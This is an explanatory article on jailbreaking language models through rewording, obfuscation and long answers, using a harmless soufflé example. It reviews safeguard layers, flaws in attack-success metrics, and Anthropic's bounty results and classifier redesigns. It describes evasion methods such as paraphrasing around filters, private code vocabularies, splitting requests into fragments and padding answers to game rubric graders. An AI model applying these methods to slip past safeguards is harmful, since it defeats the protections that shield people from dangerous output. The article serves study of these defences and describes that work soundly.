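# Jailbreaks by rewording, obfuscation and length: how they get past language-model safeguards

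## What safeguards check, and what the three families change

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to 2007, when hobbyists began breaking the restrictions on the first iPhone so that they could change carriers and install other companies' software. A user usually jailbreaks a language model by typing a request in a form that the developer did not prepare for, without breaking any code.

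Some jailbreaks need privileged access. An attacker with a copy of the model can retrain it, or use its internals to compute a string of characters that will make it answer. The three families described here need only a chat window. Rewording makes the same request in different words, style or framing, but keeps the language readable. Obfuscation disguises the text of a request or an answer through code, substitution, fragmentation or another language. The third family uses length, which can mean several things. A model whose developer has told it never to explain how to bake a soufflé serves as a harmless example for all three.

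### Between the request and the answer

A request may first go through a classifier, a separate model (or a small add-on to the main one) that scores text for harm and blocks whatever scores too high. If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. This is called safety training. If the model answers, a classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes the same sequence and reports that classifiers helped somewhat, though an automated rewording attack still succeeded more than half the time.

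Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request, but it doesn't delete the harmful information the model has learned. How likely the model is to refuse depends heavily on how its reply begins. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model writes.

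Monitoring works more slowly. The developer searches past conversations for successful jailbreaks, then retrains the model or adjusts the classifiers. These fixes can be narrow. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested about thirty jailbreaks on the leading models of that year. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every one that relied on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it against role play. It also refused a harmless control request with the same role-play framing. Yet for each of the 32 forbidden requests on the paper's main list, some other jailbreak worked on Claude v1.3.

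Developers stack these layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which only works if the layers fail on different inputs. Take two layers that each let through 10% of disguised soufflé requests. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of the requests get past both. If the failures are correlated, the share is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.5 that comes to 5.5%, more than five times as many.

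Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open models and attacked each safeguard separately. The safeguards tended to fail on the same forbidden requests, but the overlap was no greater than between two runs of the same attack on an unguarded model, and much of it arose because some requests are easier to get answered. On the main test model, the most effective safeguard was a classifier that judged both prompts and answers, which cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a model kept rewriting its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget. They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but stopped none of the attack prompts. The models are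 too old for these percentages to be a good guide to current products. The gap between the two attacks is more useful because it shows that how well a safeguard works depends on the attack.

Making a layer stricter increases false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that a safeguard blocks. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a crude answer filter, built on a list of banned phrases, in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies that also includes its own experiments. Across six hosted models, the filter cut the jailbreak success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, too large a loss for practical use.

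### What each family changes

To get the soufflé recipe by rewording, a user might ask why egg foam sets in a hot oven, or ask for a short story scene set in a kitchen. Every layer can interpret such a request, but it no longer resembles the examples used to train the model to refuse and the prompt classifier to block. The answer classifier has a better chance of catching the recipe, because a usable recipe still looks like one however the question was worded, unless the user has also arranged for the answer to change style.

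Obfuscation changes whether a layer can read the text. The user writes in a cipher, agrees on a code word for egg whites, or sends the question in pieces. If the main model can decode this and the classifier cannot, the request looks like noise to the classifier and gets through. An answer in the same cipher can get past the answer classifier too. Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it guards, a rule they called safety-capability parity. The border between obfuscation and rewording is not sharp, but an ordinary synonym counts as rewording because any reader can follow it, while a private code word counts as obfuscation.

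Obfuscation can also backfire, because the model has to understand the obfuscated request to answer it. Ministral-8B, one of the smaller models that Hong and colleagues tested, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests but to only 24.8% of the transformed versions, averaged across sixteen jailbreaks. The model often failed to understand the transformed prompts, so the lower rate does not mean it had become safer.

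Length changes how much text the model, a filter or a grader must handle (the grader is the person or program that decides whether a jailbreak worked). "Length" can mean any of four quantities, and a claim about one is little evidence about the others.

- **The prompt.** The soufflé question may sit under pages of unrelated material. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, call the proposed mechanism attention dilution: a model spreads limited attention over everything it reads, so padding leaves less of it for the forbidden part. A long prompt may also be long because it holds many examples of a model answering forbidden questions, in which case the examples may matter more than the length.
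- **The model's reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A puzzle placed in front of the soufflé question can lengthen the prompt and the reasoning together, so an experiment has to separate the two.
- **The answer.** Ten pages on eggs, ovens and French cooking may contain the recipe somewhere. Participants in a bounty programme that Anthropic ran in 2024 made use of long answers as well as paraphrase.
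- **The answer as a grader sees it.** A grader may receive a decoded, translated or shortened version. Under rubric grading, which scores an answer by how many items on a prepared list it contains, sheer volume can earn points. Length exploitation, in the strict sense, means drawing out very long answers for that reason.

Graders seem to differ in how much they favour long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises findings that some model graders favour a long answer even when it is wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model graders on general questions. Three favoured padded answers, one favoured shorter ones and one was close to neutral. Safety grading may be different. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), longer refusals earned no better safety scores than short fixed ones, although the study did not vary length alone.

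### Two explanations of why refusals fail

The most influential account, from Wei and colleagues, proposes two hypotheses. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. Giving a soufflé question a worthy educational purpose encourages the model to help. Telling the model to open its reply with an agreeable sentence does too. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, it gave the forbidden answer to 22% of requests. The figure fell to 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable sentence, which suggests that the effect depended on the content of the opening.

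The other hypothesis, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers. It may therefore have learned a cipher that no refusal example used. GPT-4 answered 3% of forbidden requests in plain text, but 34% when both the request and the answer were in a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, answered only 3% in the encoded form because it mostly could not read the encoding. This suggests that greater ability created a new vulnerability.

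Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either problem. A larger model still has to trade helpfulness against refusal, and it has more abilities for safety training to cover. Newer models refuse far more often. Hong and colleagues measured an average success rate of 4.7% for sixteen jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though one of them, an automated search that keeps altering its prompts, reached 41.8%. The rise in refusals fits Wei and colleagues' argument fairly well, since their claim was about scale and not about additional safety work.

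Both hypotheses are less certain than their popularity suggests. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the commercial models they tested, so their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws on mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the idea that safety training did not cover the combination. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that jailbreaks are inevitable because no training data are complete and no check removes every error. Those limits mean that models will make some mistakes, but they do not establish that a user can choose which ones.

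### Where surveys place the three families

Surveys differ mainly in whether they sort jailbreaks by technique or by the weakness they exploit. Chen and colleagues list seven kinds of attack on text models, several of them named after the attacker's tool, such as reinforcement learning or a second language model. Hong and colleagues sort first by the attacker's access and then by technique. Zhou and colleagues sort 43 methods by weakness. The three families fit into these categories roughly as follows.

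| Family | Hong and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Concealed intent; synonyms | Human patterns learned in training | Mostly competing objectives |
| Obfuscation | Encoding; code words; decomposition | Input unlike the training data | Mismatched generalisation |
| Length | Context length; chain of thought | Attention dilution | Many unrelated requests in a row, under mismatched generalisation |

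Length exploitation aimed at a grader doesn't fit naturally in the table, because it exploits a flaw in the measurement and may not weaken the model's refusals. Real attacks can also fit more than one row. Zhou and colleagues give one automated rewording method two labels, because its growing conversation history lengthens the context while it searches for better phrasing.

### Attack success rate

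Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated grader counts as successful. The unit of counting matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version that counts forbidden requests and allows several tries at each:

ASR(J, K) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K]

n is the number of requests, qᵢ is the i-th request, yᵢₜ is the model's answer to it on try t, K is the number of tries allowed, and J is the grader, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket equals 1 if any try succeeds.

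Suppose a tester sends ten disguised soufflé requests, once each. Six replies contain no refusal, but five of those only discuss eggs and one gives a recipe. A grader that searches for refusal phrases reports a 60% success rate, while one that looks for a recipe reports 10%. The tester then allows three tries per request, using the same model and prompts. Nine requests get at least one reply without a refusal and three get a recipe, so the graders report 90% and 30%.

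Gaps in real studies can be wider. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models with fifty requests. Translation into languages with little training text scored 96.0% when they checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a model graded the answers for specific, convincing content. In 31 of the fifty replies they inspected from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. Hong and colleagues found a comparable gap with a single grader. The grader marked 83–94% of one set of saved answers as harmful when they showed it the disguised prompt and 3–18% when they showed it the original question.

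If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the fifty requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, without any jailbreak. It answered none of them in the single-try test. With a hundred tries per request, the stricter grader counted half the requests as successes, though some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

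For these reasons, success rates from different papers are seldom comparable enough to rank. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken ranking them to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A fair comparison needs the same quantity on both sides, a grader that measures it accurately, and a decision about how to treat answer quality. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success, even if it was wrong. Jailbroken answers can be less accurate than the model's ordinary ones, a loss known as the jailbreak tax.

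## Anthropic's 2024 bounty: paraphrase and long answers

A determined attacker needs one method that keeps working from question to question, and an average success rate doesn't measure that. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for finding such a method. Its announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, invited experienced testers to attack safeguards that the company had not yet released. HackerOne, a firm that runs bounty programmes, received the reports.

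*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and its results. The target was a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that works on the large majority of forbidden questions in a domain, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues worry most about novices, who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, need help with many separate steps, and need specific instructions more than textbook knowledge. They argue that a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use to such people, while a universal one is equivalent to having a model with no safeguards.

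### The task

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, scored the applications on effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

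Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the safeguards worked, and they could use any technique. Payment rose with the number of questions answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse. Participants learned which answers had passed but not their scores, and for most of the programme they could then revise a report once. Real attackers would get no such feedback. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

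Nobody timed the participants, so Sharma and colleagues estimated how many hours they spent from usage logs. They divided the logs into equal time slots, counted each slot in which a person sent at least one query, and multiplied the count by the slot length. They chose the slot length by matching the totals to the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. People may overstate their own hours, so the true figure could be lower.

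### How Anthropic built the classifiers

The system under attack was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one that checked the prompt and one that checked the answer. Anthropic made both classifiers by retraining copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The training began with written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that list kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. If soufflés were the forbidden subject, the first list might cover recipes, the proportion of egg white to sauce and ways to prevent collapse. The second might cover omelettes, the history of French cooking and how to store eggs. A helpful-only model wrote questions on the listed topics, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. Because all the examples were synthetic, Anthropic could cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating more.

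Sharma and colleagues then varied the examples by translating them, having a model paraphrase them, changing the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, putting the questions inside known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they mixed in ordinary harmless text. Because the answer classifier was not given the question, it might not be able to interpret an answer written in a private code, so Anthropic trained the prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up such a code.

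The list of permitted topics reduces false positives and can also improve detection. In a later experiment on a similar system, training examples generated from that list improved detection of harmful text by over 40%. A developer has to set the blocking threshold high enough to let harmless text through. If a classifier confuses harmless text with similar harmful text, that threshold will be higher, and more harmful text will pass.

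Claude displays an answer while it is still writing it, so a classifier that waited for the last word would be too late. The answer classifier therefore produces a score after every token. The score estimates the probability that the whole answer, including the part still to come, will be harmful. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the training minimises

L = λ · NTP(t₁, …, tₙ) + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), with k running from 1 to n.

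Here y is the label of the complete answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and pₖ is the probability of harm predicted after k tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, −y log pₖ − (1 − y) log(1 − pₖ), which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss. Sharma and colleagues include it, with weight λ, to keep the model from fitting the labels too closely.

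The sum makes the classifier predict the label before the answer is complete. Suppose an answer opens with an instruction to separate four eggs. That opening is labelled 1 if the answer is a soufflé recipe and 0 if it is a meringue recipe, so the best prediction at that point lies somewhere between. The prediction should move towards 0 or 1 as the rest of the recipe appears.

There were two ways to define pₖ. The simple one is to take the raw score sₖ at the current token. The other is a cumulative maximum,

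pₖ = max(s₁, …, sₖ),

so that the prediction can rise but never fall. This matches what happens in use, since a system that has cut off an answer cannot take the decision back. If the raw scores at four points in an answer are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the cumulative maximum runs 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, and a threshold of 0.7 stops the answer at the third point. The drawback is that the model learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the raw score and moved gradually to the maximum:

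pₖ = (1 − ω)sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ).

The weight ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

The rule matters for jailbreaks that rely on length, because ten pages of harmless cookery after a soufflé recipe cannot lower the maximum score. Padding at the end therefore doesn't help an attacker get past this classifier, though padding at the start might still affect the scores that follow it. The long answers in the bounty seem to have helped mainly later, when a grader marked them.

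### No one answered all ten questions

Participants sent in 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28, mostly because HackerOne's reviewers had judged them not applicable or because they attacked the wrong domain, and analysed the remaining 85. Nine of these contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers, but none did so for all ten. No report matched the helpful-only model's full detail on more than five questions, and no participant matched it on more than six across all their reports.

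The questions varied widely in difficulty. At half detail, only four reports succeeded on one question, while more than thirty succeeded on another. The result depended partly on the choice of questions, since a test made up of the easiest ones might have ended with a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

One report did appear to contain answers to every question. Anthropic had connected the parts of the system incorrectly, so it could still send up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the mistake.

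Participants tried most of the techniques then in circulation. They led up to a harmful question over several turns, set up role play, encoded text, put text in images and split questions into innocent-looking parts. Two strategies predominated among the most serious reports:

- **Benign paraphrasing** replaces the dangerous terms in a question with harmless or vaguer ones. The soufflé question might become a general question about how cooks lighten baked egg dishes.
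- **Length exploitation** here meant very long answers full of technical detail and side matters.

Paraphrasing a request and getting a long answer work well together, because a vaguer question already invites a broader answer. Established universal jailbreaks that leave the harmful request in plain view were not among the successful attacks. One such jailbreak, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, works on models that have no classifiers.

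Paraphrasing worked even though Anthropic had trained the classifiers on paraphrases, probably because Sharma and colleagues designed those paraphrases to preserve the meaning of each example. Participants got through by shifting to a different question whose answer overlapped with the forbidden one. The prompt classifier then had little to flag, and often neither did the answer classifier, because the answer was general.

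Sharma and colleagues conclude that the participants mostly exploited the grading and did not defeat the safeguards. They checked high-scoring answers by hand and found that many contained the right words but too little context for anyone to act on. On one question, the pass mark was 5 points out of 12, while helpful-only answers averaged 9.2. One participant scored 8 with a single reworded question. Another reached 5 by combining the answers to four questions, two of which added nothing to the score. Neither participant's answers mentioned the forbidden subject.

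### How a rambling answer passes

To make a rubric, Anthropic collected five helpful-only answers to a forbidden question. A model listed the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topic, then merged the lists, keeping what the answers had in common. A candidate answer earned one point for each topic on which it contained at least one matching phrase. The pass mark in the bounty was half the average number of topics that the helpful-only answers covered, rounded up.

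Suppose the soufflé rubric has twelve items and the unguarded model scores 10, which makes the pass mark 5. A participant asks a broad question about oven dishes made with eggs and requests as much detail as possible. The guarded model replies with several pages on meringues, gratins and baked omelettes.

| Rubric item | Unguarded answer | Rambling answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the eggs | 1 | 1 |
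| Make a white sauce | 1 | 1 |
| Butter the dish | 1 | 1 |
| Whisk the egg whites until stiff | 1 | 1 |
| Heat the oven in advance | 1 | 1 |
| Add salt | 0 | 1 |
| Let the sauce cool before adding the yolks | 1 | 0 |
| Use the right proportion of whites to sauce | 1 | 0 |
| **Fold the whites into the sauce without losing the air** | 1 | 0 |
| Bake at a stated temperature for a stated time | 1 | 0 |
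| Keep the oven door shut | 1 | 0 |
| Serve at once | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** |

The rambling answer scores one point more than it needs to pass. The whisked whites come from the passage on meringues and the white sauce from the one on gratins, but the answer never tells the reader to combine them, so a reader who didn't already know how to make a soufflé still wouldn't know. It passes anyway because combining them, the decisive step, is worth one point, the same as the salt.

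Longer answers score higher even when each passage is mostly irrelevant. Suppose a passage has a 20% chance of touching on any given item. One passage earns 2.4 points on average. With four independent passages, the chance that an item turns up at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and the average score rises to 7.1. Anthropic instructed the grader to credit an item wherever it appeared, even in the middle of unrelated text. That was a sensible precaution against attackers who bury a real answer in padding, but it also let attackers add padding without losing points.

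For later automated tests, Anthropic added a final step, absent from the bounty, in which a model compares the answer with the original question and judges whether it really responds. The pass mark in these tests was lower, however, at only a quarter of the helpful-only score and at least two items. The soufflé pass mark would drop to 3, and grading would depend more on the final check.

Sharma and colleagues' explanation fits the way the rubric works. A grader that overcounts also strengthens the main result, because nobody reached ten answers even with generous marking. The individual scores are less reliable. Anthropic staff judged which high-scoring answers were less useful, and the paper includes only a few examples from two reports. A comparison by outside specialists who did not know where each answer came from would have been stronger evidence. Sharma and colleagues accept that the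 grader may have made errors in both directions, and that participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had reached the half-detail mark that earned payment.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial success might help an attacker. In their model, a project has N steps, all of which must succeed. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Based on the best participant's results, they assume an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, against 0.95 without safeguards. Over fifty steps, this reduces the chance of finishing the project by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. Their simulation of the process gave a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

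Those large numbers depend on the project having many steps. With five steps, the chance of success falls only from 77% to 27%. The model, which is meant only as an illustration, also assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker never notices a mistake and asks again.

### Why the unguarded model scored only 16%

After the programme, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. They counted a prompt as successful if the answer reached half the helpful-only score. About 16% of prompts succeeded against the helpful-only model, and about 14% against the model with ordinary safety training. Adding the prompt classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

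The first figure is surprising, because a model that never refuses should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues think the participants' rewording changed the questions. A helpful-only model asked about baked omelettes will explain baked omelettes well, but its answer will score badly on a rubric for soufflés. The 84% of prompts that failed on this model can't have failed because of a safeguard, since it had none.

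Safety training therefore lowered the success rate only from a maximum of about 16% to 14%, leaving about seven eighths of the achievable successes. It did not stop 86% of attacks, as the 14% figure might suggest. With both classifiers in place, about 3% of the achievable successes remained, a large improvement even by this stricter measure. However, participants wrote the prompts while facing both classifiers, and might have written quite different ones against safety training alone.

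In another test in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and discarded those that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Of the remaining prompts, 86% succeeded against a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training but no classifiers, compared with 14% in the bounty sample. The main difference is that the filtering removed questions that had drifted away from their targets, which the bounty sample still contained. The newer model was therefore probably not six times easier to break.

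### What the safeguards cost

The system that survived the bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues had chosen to put robustness first, but the high refusal rate weakens the security result, because a safeguard that refuses so many ordinary conversations will stop many attacks through strictness alone.

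Anthropic built a second version. It retrained the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to serve as the classifiers, extended the list of permitted topics, used more varied training data and reset the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with this version than without classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, adds that the increase was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing required. The classifiers reduced the success rate of the 10,000 generated prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

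The fall from 44% to 0.38 points is not quite a like-for-like comparison, because the second version had rules about chemical weapons only, while the bounty system covered a wider field. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the bounty's rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, still a very large reduction. On the sample of bounty prompts, the improved system let through even less than the original. But no participant had attacked it directly, so replaying those prompts could not show how well it would resist people who adapted to it.

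The 4.4% figure also does not settle how well benign paraphrasing works. When Sharma and colleagues prepared the generated prompts, they removed any whose answer no longer overlapped enough with the answer to the original question. This is a reasonable way to build a clean test, but it also removes rewordings that drift from the original question, which did best in the bounty. The figure therefore mostly covers disguises that leave the question intact, such as encodings, translations and faithful paraphrases.

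Sharma and colleagues measured false positives on 1,000 real conversations about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry exam questions from one general test and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chemists with advanced questions were therefore the most likely to be blocked. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble with the chemistry.

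The prompt classifier used almost all the extra computing because it was the same size as the answer classifier but processed about 97% of the tokens. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average prompt, including the conversation before it, was 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607.

Stopping an answer partway can still let harmful information through, because the user has already seen the beginning. Sharma and colleagues took the answers that the second version's answer classifier had stopped, cut each one where the score first crossed the threshold, and had a model judge the text before the cut. Harmful information appeared in 117 of these partial answers, or 1.17% of all the jailbreak attempts in the test.

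### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

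Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one participant had cleared them all, though without a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the end there were four winners, and one of them, a two-person team, had found a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. A second winner's jailbreak was borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two winners used several jailbreaks to get through the levels. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

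The first universal jailbreak came about a week after Anthropic presented a paper that reported none, but the two results are compatible. If an hour of attack was equally effective in both tests, a universal jailbreak that took 1,600 hours to find on average would have about a 5% chance of going unfound for 4,720 hours. One discovery in 3,700 hours is a lower rate than that, so it is consistent with finding none in 4,720. The bounty suggests that universal jailbreaks were rare and took a lot of effort to find, which is close to how Anthropic's researchers describe their aim. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* cites an interview in which Mrinank Sharma, the Anthropic paper's first author, said that no security system is perfect and that what matters is how much effort an attack takes.

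The successful techniques were different this time. Anthropic lists role play, harmless words substituted for dangerous ones, ciphers and encodings that got past the answer classifier, and prompt injection, which means slipping in text that the model mistakes for instructions. Long answers are not on the list, and the grading may be part of the reason. In the demonstration, Claude compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and decided whether they shared enough detail, which probably made it harder to collect stray points. But Anthropic had also changed the questions and the prizes, so the switch to obfuscation can't be attributed to the grader alone.

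This grader had faults too. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, apparently because it treated the material as harmful. According to Anthropic, a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Most of the people affected had submitted again.

The demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

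In May 2025, Anthropic opened another invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants moved on to Claude Opus 4 later that month, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further attacks on this generation of classifiers produced four jailbreaks that answered every target question with half the detail of a helpful-only model. The finders estimated that these took an average of 27 hours of work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues redesigned the system in response.

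## Obfuscated requests and answers: why Anthropic redesigned its filters

Cunningham and colleagues found that two kinds of obfuscation had got past the 2025 classifiers. In one, the reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a longer text such as a computer program, and has the model reassemble them. A user who wanted the soufflé recipe might hide the question in a long shopping list, one word every few lines.

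An output obfuscation attack disguises the answer. For example, a user might have the model adopt a private vocabulary in which egg whites are "clouds" and the oven is a "valley", then explain how long to leave the clouds in the warm valley. Participants in Anthropic's tests had the model replace chemical names with harmless words, or answer in metaphors and riddles. Anyone who recognises a standard text encoding can decode the answer without the prompt, but an answer in a private vocabulary makes sense only to someone who has read that vocabulary.

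Both kinds of attack made the model less accurate, and one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test by more than half. But the drop varied so much between attacks that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced accuracy less.

### Why separate filters missed them

The old system blocked an exchange if either of two scores was too high:

block if f(prompt) > a or g(answer) > b.

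The score g depends only on the answer, so a story about clouds in a valley gets the same score whether the user asked for a fairy tale or a disguised recipe. If Anthropic sets b low enough to block the recipe, it blocks the fairy tale too. A more accurate classifier that still saw only the answer wouldn't help, because the prompt is what shows which one the user asked for.

That left only the prompt classifier, which had been trained against private codes, to stop such attacks. It had to detect the code before the model used it, even though people also invent vocabularies for games and stories.

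Reconstruction attacks were even harder for the prompt classifier to catch, because they split the request into pieces. The model puts the pieces together only when it starts to answer, after the prompt classifier has finished. If the user also asks for the answer in a disguised format, the answer classifier can miss the reassembled text too.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores each new batch of tokens as the model writes, taking into account the whole conversation so far. The system stores intermediate results for the prompt so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch.

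The classifier now receives the cloud recipe together with the vocabulary that explains it. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers in the classifier's training data. Anthropic ran an existing prompt classifier, a retrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the whole exchange, and it needed no special training for the new role.

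An attacker can still look for a disguise that the main model can interpret but the classifier can't. The classifier was smaller than Claude Opus 4, the model it guarded, so the gap in ability that Wei and colleagues warned about remained. However, the attacker can no longer use the easier method of putting the key to the disguise where the classifier has no access to it.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, because answers now had to be checked by a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

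### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier scores every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious. The larger classifier decides whether to block them.

A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing but doesn't bother the user, so Anthropic could set the first threshold low. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, far more than any usable product could refuse. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, so the cascade needs roughly

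1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

of the computing required to run the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that.

The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of that reduction, because an updated second-stage classifier and better engineering cut compute to a third on their own.

A cascade's weakness is that an exchange the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red teaming. That protects against attacks similar to those examples, but a new kind of attack only has to get past the small first-stage classifier.

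### A probe that works while the model writes

Since the first stage accounted for most of the remaining cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b.

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant. The score zₜ is a logit, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, and a positive logit means a higher chance.

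The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A simple probe of this kind raises too many false alarms, because one token with an unusually high score can stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the last M tokens during training:

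z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16.

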